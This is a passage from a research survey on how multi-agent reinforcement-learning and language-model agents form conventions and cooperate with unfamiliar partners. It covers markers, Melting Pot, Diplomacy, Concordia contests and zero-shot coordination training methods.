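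The payoffs in a coordination game also discourage people from faking markers, because a person with the wrong badge only attracts partners who behave differently. A badge that meant "I help others who wear this" would be easier to abuse, since a cheat could wear it, accept help and give none. McElreath and colleagues argue that markers can still be reliable for norms that require sacrifice if the group punishes violations harshly enough. Markers are less reliable in bargaining problems, where an agent that always yields could gain by wearing the badge of one that never does.

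Efferson, Lalive and Fehr (2008), in *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*, tested the idea in the laboratory. They divided ten players into two groups of five. In one group, a pair earned 41 points each if both chose A and 21 if both chose B. In the other group, the payoffs were reversed. A mismatched pair earned 1 point each. In each of 80 rounds, every player chose a letter and a shape, a triangle or a circle. One player from each group then secretly swapped places, and the players could ask for a partner with their own shape.

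The shapes meant nothing at first, but when players kept the shapes they had chosen, the shapes gradually came to predict the letters. By the last five rounds, 87 per cent of these players asked for a partner with the same shape, compared with about half when a computer reassigned the shapes at random each round. Players earned an average of 27.5 points per round when they kept their shapes and 20.8 when the computer reassigned them.

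In a second experiment, players had to give up 1 point to get a partner with the same shape. In later rounds, 55 to 60 per cent of players still asked for one when they could change their own shape during the game, compared with 15 to 25 per cent when they had to keep their first shape. The fixed shapes never became good predictors of a player's letter, because a player who changed groups could adopt the new group's letter but not its shape.

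This mechanism doesn't require human psychology, so artificial agents could also develop badges if they learn from payoffs, have some choice of partner, and can display a signal that they are able to change. A developer's or model's name is more like the fixed shape. It may predict an agent's norms at release, but the agent would keep the same name even if it later adapted to a new community.

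## Do trained populations keep cooperating when strangers join?

Researchers have also mixed separately trained AI populations in games where the players' interests partly conflict. Agents often do worse, sometimes far worse, with strangers than with their training partners, but it is usually hard to tell why.

### How Melting Pot works

The best-known test of this kind is Melting Pot, a set of small simulated worlds built at DeepMind. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) explains the test's purpose with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars have to cope with both.

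A Melting Pot test has three ingredients. The substrate is the physical part of the world, including the map, the objects and the rules. The focal population consists of the agents under test, and the background population consists of agents they have never met. A substrate combined with a background population is a scenario. Testing works like this:

1. Researchers train the focal population on the substrate by any method they like, but never with the background agents.
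2. The designers train the background agents separately, often with special rewards that give them a particular habit, such as cleaning a river only while others are cleaning it.
3. For each test, a program fills some of the *N* seats with focal agents and the rest with background agents.
4. The agents play. A focal agent can react to what it sees, but its weights stay fixed.

The score is the average return of the focal agents alone:

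R̄ = (1/*m*) Σ *c*ᵢ E[*R*ᵢ]

Here *R*ᵢ is the total reward of the agent in seat *i*, and E means the average over many games. The number *c*ᵢ is 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a background agent, and *m* is the number of focal agents.

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the strangers, which tests whether their cooperation survives a few outsiders. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority and may have to adopt the majority's conventions. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) compares this mixing to immigration from many cultures to one place. It expands the suite from 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, most of them mixed-motive.

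### Four visitors in a green field

One visitor scenario uses Allelopathic Harvest, the berry game in which Vinitsky and colleagues trained their punishing agents. Four focal agents join twelve background agents that plant green berries. The focal agents prefer red berries, which are worth 2 points to them instead of 1, but the background agents replant so persistently that the focal agents cannot make the whole field red.

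The field has 348 plants. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with a probability of 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour, and a game lasts 2,000 steps. Suppose the agents eat every berry as soon as it ripens, all of them eat the same number, and the visitors get all the red ones. The visitors can either accept a green field or keep a quarter of it red:

| | Whole field green | A quarter of the field red |
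|---|---|---|
| Berries that ripen during the game | 1,211 | 757 |
| Berries per agent | 76 | 47 |
| Points per visitor | 76 | 66 |

A visitor that insists on red loses about 10 points, not counting the time it spends replanting. To do well, it has to notice that the plants and the other agents are mostly green, give up its preference and help plant green. If it doesn't, each resident loses 29 berries, but the score doesn't include this loss because it covers only the focal agents.

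In another scenario, the focal agents are instead the residents, who plant red while a single visitor keeps replanting in green. Leibo and colleagues intend the residents to shoot the visitor with their beams. A population does well in both scenarios if its agents yield to the majority when they are visitors and punish dissent when they are residents, which requires them to work out which group is larger.

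Agents can also retaliate because they misread a convention. In Clean Up, seven agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. In one scenario, four residents alternate between eating for 250 steps and cleaning for 250. Visitors who arrive during the eating phase may conclude that the residents are free riders and refuse to clean from then on. They would do better to clean during that phase and eat once the residents start cleaning.

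### What the first agents achieved

Leibo and colleagues tested three reinforcement-learning algorithms, each in an ordinary version and a "prosocial" version whose agents shared their rewards during training. The three ordinary versions performed about equally well in mixed-motive games.

Sharing rewards often made agents less robust to strangers. In the Bach or Stravinsky and Stag Hunt games, two of the prosocial (reward-sharing) versions matched their ordinary counterparts in training but scored closer to random play among strangers. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play.

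These results are now mainly of historical interest because the algorithms are old and the scores are relative. On each scenario, the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1, so a score of 1 doesn't mean that an agent cooperated well, and adding a stronger agent would lower the other agents' scores.

### A contest won by recognising strangers

In 2023, organisers invited teams to submit agents for four of the substrates. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 8 of the 23 teams in the final evaluation beat the best earlier baseline on average across 51 scenarios they hadn't seen.

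The winning team used hand-written rules for each substrate rather than learning, including ways for its agents to recognise one another. In Territory: Rooms, where agents claim walls for reward and can permanently remove each other, its agents started with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. They treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a stranger, and attacked strangers they could reach. The sequence works like the markers in McElreath and colleagues' model, except that the team built it in before the agents met.

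In the berry game, one version of the winning program turned plants red and shot green players that came within range. Among green residents, this is the opposite of what the visitor scenario was meant to encourage. (The team also submitted a version that preferred green.)

High scores often came at the strangers' expense. Trivedi and colleagues found that background agents often did badly when they played with high-scoring teams, especially teams with hand-written rules. In one recorded game, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory. The top two teams also did very well on a few substrates and very badly on others, which the overall average hid.

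In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the results to find out which abilities explained them. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the demands it made, such as following conventions or reciprocating. Tešić and colleagues modelled each entry's expected score in a scenario as the product of seven factors, one for each demand. If the scenario made a demand, the factor was the entry's ability to meet it. Otherwise, the factor was a base rate representing how well the entry did when the demand was absent.

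The top entries had higher base rates, so much of their lead seems to have come from scenarios that didn't require these social abilities. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for convention following and reciprocity than some of the leaders. The estimates are rough, because some abilities were needed in only a few scenarios and the model didn't account for differences between substrates. Still, they give little reason to treat the ranking as a measure of how well agents adapt to foreign conventions.

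### Diplomacy among people and machines

Melting Pot's designers chose the habits of the background agents. In the board game Diplomacy, researchers could compare habits learned from human games with habits developed without human examples.

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and give all their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so players need temporary allies even though only one of them can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to infer each other's intentions from the moves.

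*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players with a luck-adjusted average score of 78 per cent. In the seven-player game, one agent played against six copies of another. The opponents included SearchBot, an earlier agent built on records of human games, and a new agent whose networks were trained on human games and then improved by self-play. An agent as good as its opponents would score one seventh, or 14.3 per cent.

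| Lone agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-initialised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-initialised agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scored somewhat less than an equal share among SearchBots, while a lone SearchBot among DORAs scored almost nothing. If DORA were simply the stronger player, it should have done well in both tests. Two DORAs from separate training runs also did badly with each other, scoring 7.5 per cent in one direction and 3.2 per cent in the other.

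Bakhtin and colleagues think the agents had settled into different equilibria. A supporting order has to match the attack exactly, so allies need the same expectations about who will attack, who will support and where. An outsider with different habits therefore fails to support the others' attacks and gets no support for its own.

The human-initialised agent won more than a third of the points when it played against six SearchBots, so being alone among six identical opponents doesn't by itself explain the low scores. Its training had kept it close to human play, because the researchers stopped training early and never updated the network that suggested moves during its training games.

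Later work trained agents with human regularisation, which penalises an agent for departing too far from a model of how people play. The penalty is much like the one that kept Wang and colleagues' simulated drivers close to human driving. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), three expert players compared two versions of Diplodocus, a regularised agent, with DORA and one other agent. Every expert chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with. One called DORA very non-human and expected to win more easily in games that included it. Three opinions are limited evidence, but they fit the scores. Staying close to human play helps with people and with agents that play like them, but the human-initialised agent still got only 3.2 per cent among DORAs.

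### Language models in unfamiliar company

The successor to the Melting Pot contest replaced the grid worlds with stories run in Concordia, where agents describe what they want to do in ordinary language and a "game master" program determines what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2024 contest, to which 25 teams submitted agents. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and played games on a reality show.

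Every agent ran on the same language model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so the teams competed only on the surrounding software. The 14 test scenarios again included resident and visitor modes, and the teams didn't know the settings or the other characters in advance.

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scenarios that called for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

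The organisers labelled the five settings by the abilities they required, and only the reality show has the convention-following label. The drop for conventions could therefore come from anything else that makes the reality show difficult.

The final round gives a clearer sign that an entry's success depends on which agents it plays with. The five highest-ranked entries played again with one another and the baseline. The entry previously ranked first came last, behind the baseline, and the entry previously ranked fourth won. Some of this change may be noise, since the entries' earlier ratings were close.

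These scores are weak evidence about current agents. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and it sometimes failed to produce a meaningful answer. Several teams also reported much higher scores in the development scenarios than in the final test, which suggests they had tuned their software to familiar situations.

### What a low score can mean

Agents can score badly with strangers because they play badly with everyone. In Melting Pot's cooking games, none of the 2021 agents beat random play even with their training partners, so we can't learn anything about conventions from their failures with strangers. Comparing agents' scores with strangers to their scores in self-play is enough to detect this problem.

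The strangers may also be impossible to cooperate with. In Melting Pot's version of Chicken, an agent that plays "dove" gets 3 when it meets another dove and 2 when it meets a "hawk", while two hawks get nothing. An agent can get at most 2 against a committed hawk, so the point it loses compared with meeting a dove is due to its partner's aggression, not a misunderstanding.

Leibo and colleagues estimated the highest achievable score in each scenario by training an extra agent, the "exploiter", directly on it. But in some games that require restraint, the exploiter was too selfish to do well and other agents outscored it, so its score is an unreliable estimate of the maximum.

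Testing for a clash of norms requires changing the majority's convention while keeping everything else the same. Two practice scenarios in the 2023 contest varied the convention, with agents visiting a population that planted red berries in one and green in the other. But an agent that prefers red would earn less in the green field even if it adapted perfectly. Under the simplifying assumptions used above, it would earn 151 points in a fully red field and 76 in a fully green one. Melting Pot's pure coordination game allows a cleaner comparison because all the colours are worth the same.

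Testing in both directions also helps, because if one DORA run had simply produced a weaker player, the other run's agent should have scored above 14.3 per cent as the visitor. Neither agent did, so a difference in skill can't explain both results. Incompatible conventions could explain them, but so could the kind of brittleness Gessler and colleagues found in the cooperative kitchens.

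## Does training with varied partners prevent these failures?

DORA and the self-play agents in Overcooked did badly with strangers after training only with copies of themselves. The obvious remedy is to train agents with many different partners. This clearly improves their play with strangers in cooperative games, but an agent can improve without learning anything about the strangers' conventions.

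In the corridor, for instance, an agent trained with varied partners might learn to tolerate a partner that blocks it, waiting instead of punishing it. It might learn to recognise a convention it has practised, and keep right once it sees its partner do so. Or it might learn to infer a convention that none of its training partners had, such as giving way to anyone coming from the north. Hu and colleagues point out that a policy can tolerate random noise and still fail when a partner's convention changes, so a higher score with strangers doesn't show which of these abilities the agent has.

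### Partners from many runs

Self-play works well in competitive games such as Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) suggests why. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps a well-trained agent, but in a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move can hurt both players.

Training a whole group together doesn't solve the problem. When agents share a reward, they all gain by playing the same way, so the group loses its variety as it learns. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, therefore kept the partners apart. Their method, fictitious co-play, works like this:

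1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each with its own random seed.
2. Save a copy of each agent before it has learned anything, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end of training. This gives 96 partners.
3. Freeze the partners, so that they no longer learn.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool, to maximise its average reward across them.

The partners can't adapt, so the new agent must adapt to them. Partners from different seeds should have different conventions, and partners from different stages of training should have different levels of skill. Researchers often use "population-based training" as a general name for methods that build a pool of partners and then train an agent to do well with all of them.

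Strouse and colleagues tested what each source of variety contributed in Overcooked, counting soups delivered per game:

| Unfamiliar partner | All three stages | Final stage only | Final stage only, varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Agents in the middle column trained with 32 skilled partners from separate runs but still did poorly. Adding unskilled copies of those partners to the training more than doubled their score with the agent that imitates human play. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning to tolerate clumsy partners, especially in the last row, where the partner is untrained and has no convention to recognise.

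The gains carried over to play with people. In a study with 114 participants, teams of one human and one agent delivered the most soups when the agent was trained with fictitious co-play, and participants preferred that agent to the others. It also used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

### Why random seeds may not be enough

When training partners come from separate runs, the variety of conventions among them depends on chance. For example, agents that learn to signal four numbers with four letters can use 24 one-to-one codes. If each of 32 runs settles on one of these at random, a given code is missing from the pool with probability (23/24)³², or about 26 per cent, so the pool will lack about six codes on average. Training may also favour some codes over others, and a code that only one run in a hundred reaches will be missing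 from 72 per cent of such pools.

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by pairing trained agents with hand-scripted strangers and recording each agent's score with its worst partner. In one game, two agents try to meet at one of four equally good landmarks. Agents trained with fictitious co-play and agents trained only with fully trained self-play partners both scored 0 with their worst partner in this game. Both also scored 0 in Overcooked, where neither ever put an onion in a pot.

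### Rewarding partners for being different

Designers can instead reward partners for differing. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) uses the entropy of the population's average policy, which measures how unpredictable an action is when a randomly chosen partner takes it. With two partners, the entropy is one bit if one always goes left and the other always goes right, and zero if both always go left. But it is also one bit if both partners choose left or right at random with equal probability, even though their policies are identical.

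Another method, Trajectory Diversity, avoids this by measuring diversity with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which subtracts the randomness of the individual partners and so would give the two coin-tossers a score of zero. The method compares whole sequences of play and trains the partners together with an agent that must do well with all of them. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) extends it by training several such populations with different auxiliary rewards and having the resulting agents vote on each action.

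Neither measure captures whether a difference matters for the task. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) illustrates this problem with Overcooked, where two cooks can take different routes through a kitchen while doing the same job. A more direct approach is to reward partners for a high self-play score and a low cross-play score with the rest of the pool. If one partner in the corridor keeps left, the next does best by keeping right. According to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), LIPO trains all the partners at once, while CoMeDi trains them one at a time against frozen predecessors, which is more stable.

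A partner can also lower its cross-play score by sabotaging the task. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) prevents this by allowing only policies that would be the best choice with at least one possible partner.

Teiletche and colleagues have a language model invent the partners. It writes many short descriptions of ways to play, keeps the best and turns each into a program. Other models check recordings of the program against its description and suggest corrections. The scripted strangers in their tests came from people, not from a language model. These are the average scores with the worst partner:

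| Training partners | Meeting at a landmark | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained self-play agents | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |
| PopGen | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |

CoMeDi did well in the landmark game, where the only difficulty is that partners may choose different places, but it came last in foraging and hunting. PopGen's Overcooked scores have a standard deviation of 44.6 across five runs, so one or two good runs account for most of the average.

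More variety can even make coordination worse. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built the most behaviourally diverse population in their Overcooked comparison, and agents trained with it coordinated worse with new partners. None of the diversity measures they tried predicted success well. A population helped more if it led the agent to learn to model its partners.

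There is also a limit to what any pool can achieve. *ROTATE* (2025) generates the teammates with which an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In its example, one teammate always fetches the first of two objects and another always fetches the second. Any policy falls short with at least one of them, presumably because the agent has to start moving before it can tell which teammate it has.

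### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Gessler and colleagues found that unfamiliar situations cause many apparent coordination failures. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) extended this work by training an agent only with itself, but in a huge variety of environments.

The first experiment used a small game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and score when they stand on different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents. Self-play agents learn a convention about who goes up and who goes down, and can clash with strangers, as in the corridor. Fictitious co-play teaches an agent to respond to its partner, but the agent fails if the squares move slightly. Cross-environment Cooperation moves the agents and squares at the start of every training episode.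 An agent trained this way scored 0.931 with strangers in the fixed version, which it had never trained on. An agent that always responded perfectly would score 0.955.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. On 100 new kitchens, agents trained with fictitious co-play in a single kitchen scored 0 with unfamiliar partners. So did agents trained with E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner's actions and learns to predict them. Agents trained across many kitchens coped with new kitchens and partners. Further training in one kitchen made them better there but worse elsewhere.

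Eighty people then each played in one of two standard kitchens. Although the cross-environment agents had never seen these kitchens, they outscored fictitious co-play agents that had trained in them. E3T, which had also trained in them, scored higher still. Participants nevertheless rated the cross-environment agents as more adaptable and less frustrating, and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues interpret getting out of people's way as a general norm the agents had learned. This kind of tolerance is useful because stepping aside helps no matter which convention the other player follows.

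Varied surroundings don't prevent conventions from forming, though. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a foraging game with two goals, where both agents must go to the same one. Cross-environment agents handled new goal positions well with familiar partners, but with new partners they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. Conventions also survived in one of the standard kitchens, where some cross-environment agents holding an onion just below a pot preferred to walk left and others preferred to go up to the pot.

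Zhang and colleagues combined the two remedies. They trained a pool of partners across many kitchens, saved copies from several stages of training, and then trained a new agent with that pool, again across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict what the game would look like a moment later, which requires anticipating its partner. This agent outscored all five alternatives in games with 73 people, and cross-play scores dropped when the prediction task was removed. The agent's internal state also carried information about its partner's skill, which suggests it had learned something about its partner, though judging skill is different from recognising a convention.

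The most useful training examples may be particular combinations of partner and kitchen. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) drew on 6,000 kitchens and repeatedly trained an agent on the combinations that gave the lowest scores. The agent beat three alternatives on five new kitchens with a partner modelled on human play. Choosing combinations by low score worked better than choosing them by how far the agent fell short of the best possible score, as *ROTATE* does.

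### Partners with human reflexes

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, October 2026) varied the partners' physical limits instead of their strategies. It used Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to touch down near the centre of a landing pad. The agent under test controlled only the main engine and its partner only the side thrusters, so neither could land alone. Both received the same reward.

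Each constrained partner had a different set of limits, based on research into human reactions:

- It saw the craft with an average delay of 80 to 110 milliseconds.
- It took another 60 to 80 milliseconds to carry out a decision, and then needed 120 to 150 milliseconds to recover.
- It didn't notice small changes in speed or tilt.

These partners first learned to fly the whole craft alone. The researchers then froze them and let them control only the side thrusters. In each episode, the agent under test trained with a random partner from a pool of 45. The fictitious co-play pool also had 45 partners, saved at three stages of 15 training runs. In this version of population-based training, each of 46 agents trained with the other 45. A final group of agents learned together with their partners in the ordinary way.

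For the test, ten separately trained agents of each type played with 15 partners from each of the four families. Nearly all the partners were new to them. That gave 6,000 games for each combination of agent type and partner family.

| How the agent trained | Return with its own partner family | Return with the other three | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 (23.1 to 125.3) |
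| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 (−58.3 to −15.8) |
| Fictitious co-play | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 (−70.7 to −28.9) |
| Learning together | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 (−51.1 to 5.5) |

Agents from population-based training and fictitious co-play scored worse with partners from outside their own partner family, while agents trained with constrained partners scored better. But all four types of agent scored lowest with the constrained partners. Those partners therefore lower the outside-family scores (second column) for the other three types and the own-family scores (first column) for agents trained with constrained partners.

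The published differences allow a rough correction for the constrained partners, with whom agents from population-based training averaged about 193 and those from fictitious co-play about 183. When these partners are excluded, the drops shrink to about 10 and 22 points, and agents that learned together with their partners gain about 5. Most of the contrast in the table therefore comes from one difficult set of partners.

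Simmons and colleagues make a fairer comparison by looking only at partner families that neither agent had trained with. Agents trained with constrained partners, which are slow and inattentive, scored 4.5 points lower than agents from population-based training and 4.0 points higher than agents from fictitious co-play. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero, so training with constrained partners did not measurably reduce scores with competent ones. When paired with constrained partners, the agents trained with them scored 20.8 points higher than the fictitious co-play agents, which had not trained with such partners.

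This is also evidence of tolerance. The constrained partners learned to fly alone, so they had no chance to develop a convention with a teammate, and they differ mainly in how fast they react and how much they notice. They resemble people more than unconstrained agents do. Twenty human players pressed the side thrusters an average of 0.94 times a second, compared with 1.62 for constrained agents and 6.12 for unconstrained ones. Simmons and colleagues plan a study with 100 people to test whether results with artificial partners predict how well agents work with humans.

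### Guessing the partner's type

An agent trained with everyone may settle on a compromise that works tolerably with all its partners and very well with none. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in a game much like the code example above. One player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends a letter. The second player either guesses the number, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong, or skips the round for 0 points. The second player then sees the true number, and the game continues for 16 rounds. As the training pool grew to include more codes, a single agent trained with the whole pool found it harder to adapt.

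Their alternative trains several specialists and chooses between them:

1. Train a pool of partners with randomly varied rewards.
2. Measure how similar two partners are by dividing their cross-play score by their self-play score. In the corridor, two left-keepers would get 1, and a left-keeper and a right-keeper would get 0.
3. Group similar partners and train one specialist for each group.
4. For each group, train a network to predict what such a partner is about to do, such as pick up an onion. Train one more network on all the groups together.
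5. In play, start with a random specialist. Then find the group whose network agrees best with the general one, and switch to its specialist.

In Overcooked, Ni and colleagues' method matched or beat a single agent trained with the whole pool in six of seven kitchens when players could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't. Removing either the grouping or the choice of specialist lowered the scores. When the researchers enlarged the pool from 5 partners to 75 in one difficult kitchen, their method improved more than the single agent did.

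This is the clearest evidence here that agents can recognise a familiar way of playing. But the unfamiliar partners in the test came from the same training procedure as the pool, and the method can only choose from the specialists it already has. Sriraman and colleagues also use a known set of conventions. They train an agent with partners that can follow only some of them, so that it learns to identify which ones a partner supports.

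The number game shows how recognition differs from inference. Suppose a partner's new code is a familiar one with two letters swapped. A player that sticks to the familiar code is right half the time and earns 0 on average, the same as if it skipped every round. A player that remembered the true numbers could work out any one-to-one code after seeing three different letters, which takes about 4.3 rounds on average if all numbers are equally likely.

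### When interests conflict

The evidence is weaker for mixed-motive games. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, varied how much agents cared about others. Each agent received

*U* = *r* − *w* |θ* − θ|

where *r* is its reward from the game and *w* is a weight. The angle θ, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own, describes how the group's rewards are actually shared, and θ* is the angle the agent prefers. An agent with θ* at 0° wants everything for itself, one at 45° wants equal shares, and one at 90° wants everything to go to the others.

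The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, which played HarvestPatch and Cleanup in groups of five. In HarvestPatch, apples grow back only if the agents leave some nearby apples unpicked. Cleanup is the river-cleaning game that Melting Pot also uses. The median agent earned more in populations with mixed preferences than in uniform ones (27.8 versus 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Cleanup). In uniform populations of altruists, most agents worked for the group while a few collected nearly all the apples.

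The mixed and uniform populations differed in their average preferences as well as their variety. The only average that occurred in both was 45°. At that angle, mixed populations earned a total of 764 in HarvestPatch and uniform ones earned 666, with large variation between runs, and in Cleanup both earned almost nothing. All these agents also played with members of their own population, so the results provide little evidence about how they would play with outsiders.

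McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) later did test agents with outsiders. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, they trained populations of one, two, four or eight agents and then mixed agents from different populations. They measured variety as the chance that two random members of a population would act differently in the same situation, and it rose with population size in every game. Larger populations produced better agents in Overcooked and in the team game Capture the Flag, where the skill rating rose from 751 for one agent to 1,145 for a population of 16. Population size made no detectable difference in HarvestPatch (*F* = 0.06, *p* = 1.0) or in a traffic game.

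One possible reason is that the agents in HarvestPatch differed in their movements but not in their norms. In the 2020 experiments, selfish populations never learned to leave enough apples for the patch to regrow. If the same happened here, a larger population gave each agent more partners to train with, but those partners were selfish too.

Training against varied opponents can teach agents to adapt during a game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a mixture of simple fixed strategies and other learning agents. They weren't told which opponent they faced, but learned to identify it from its play and respond accordingly. Two such learners came to cooperate with each other, but only if they had needed to identify varied opponents in training. An agent that adapts to its opponent can be exploited,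 and the learners' attempts to exploit each other pushed both towards cooperation.

These agents kept learning together, so their cooperation isn't evidence about first meetings between strangers. They also played the prisoner's dilemma, which has no competing fair outcomes. To test inference in a bargaining problem, researchers would train agents with partners that follow several welfare functions, then pair them with partners that follow a welfare function not used in training.

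## How can an agent work out a foreign group's norms?

Training with many partners prepares an agent for conventions like those it has practised. To handle an unfamiliar convention, it needs evidence about the group it is joining, such as recordings of what the residents do or whom they punish. It also needs some idea of which conventions or rules are possible.

### Adding examples to self-play

An agent can't learn a whole task by copying a handful of examples from the residents, because the examples cover too few situations. Self-play teaches the task, but the agent may settle on a convention the residents don't use. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) combines self-play with copying the residents.

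Their agent trains in a simulator before it joins the group. It has a small set of examples, each recording a situation *s* and the action *a* that a resident took there. All the simulated agents learn together, and each adjusts its policy π to increase

*J*(π) + λ Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here *J* is the agent's expected reward given how the others play, and the sum runs over the examples for its own seat. The logarithm is 0 if the policy is certain to choose the recorded action, and falls as that action becomes less likely. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments.

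The method assumes that the residents are in equilibrium. Many policies fit a few examples, but far fewer are also part of an equilibrium.

Lerer and Peysakhovich explain the effect with a simpler learning rule, in which players take turns switching to the best response to the others' current policies. The examples only change the starting point. Suppose five agents each choose left or right and earn a point for every other agent on the same side. If they all start at random, they have a one in two chance of ending up on the left. Now suppose the visitor has seen two residents keep left and starts those two on the left. The group then ends up on the left unless the other three all start on the right, so the chance rises to seven in eight.

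They prove a general version for two-player games. The proof assumes that the switching always ends in an equilibrium, and that moving one player's policy closer to a convention never moves the partner's best response away from it. Under these assumptions, every starting point that led to a convention still leads there after examples of that convention are added, and at least one possible example makes new starting points lead there too.

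Treating the examples as a permanent constraint could make a bad outcome stable. For example, if one of the five agents could never leave the left, the group could remain split with four on the right and one on the left. In theory, the weight λ should therefore shrink to zero during training, although keeping it fixed caused no visible trouble in the experiments.

In the traffic experiment, ten agents crossed a grid, gaining 1 point for each destination reached and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. Across twenty self-play runs, the agents learned to drive on the left in some and on the right in others. With 20 examples, two per agent, a newly trained driver learned the convention of the nine agents it would join. Imitation alone failed with so few examples.

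A communication game had many more possible conventions. A speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, which has to go to that landmark. This allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 codes with a different symbol for each landmark. A new speaker could learn the code by imitation alone, since it only has to match landmarks with symbols. A new listener also has to learn how to move, and imitation alone failed badly even with hundreds of examples, while the combined method needed relatively few.

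Examples of other agents' behavior can lead an agent to a convention that it would hardly ever find by itself. In a version of the Stag Hunt, two agents could collect plants worth 1 each or step on a stag together for 5 each, while a lone hunter got nothing. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt in any run, so the researchers altered the rewards to produce partners that hunted. With a moderate number of examples from these partners, agents trained on the original rewards often learned to hunt, and they outscored pairs trained together by self-play.

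Complete examples can be hard to collect, because each has to include what the resident was responding to. In *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) supplement these with a larger set of actions recorded without their situations. They compare this to a French driver in England, who can see that everyone keeps left without knowing what each driver sees or intends. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the agent's actions from the residents', while the agent learns to make them harder to tell apart.

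Suppose there are four equally common situations and two actions, so there are 16 possible fixed policies. If the residents take each action half the time, only six of them remain possible. If the residents always take the same action, only one does.

In three tasks, this method sometimes needed only half as many complete examples to do as well as the alternatives. But it still needs a few. In an image-coding task, a new network clustered its codes correctly but matched the clusters to the wrong digits until it had eight complete examples. An unrepresentative sample of actions can do more harm, because it pushes the agent towards a convention that the residents don't follow.

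Both methods train a new agent for each group. *CooT* (2025) instead trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on full interaction histories. When the transformer is paired with an unfamiliar partner, it uses the record of their play so far to predict the action that best complements the partner's behaviour, without changing its weights.

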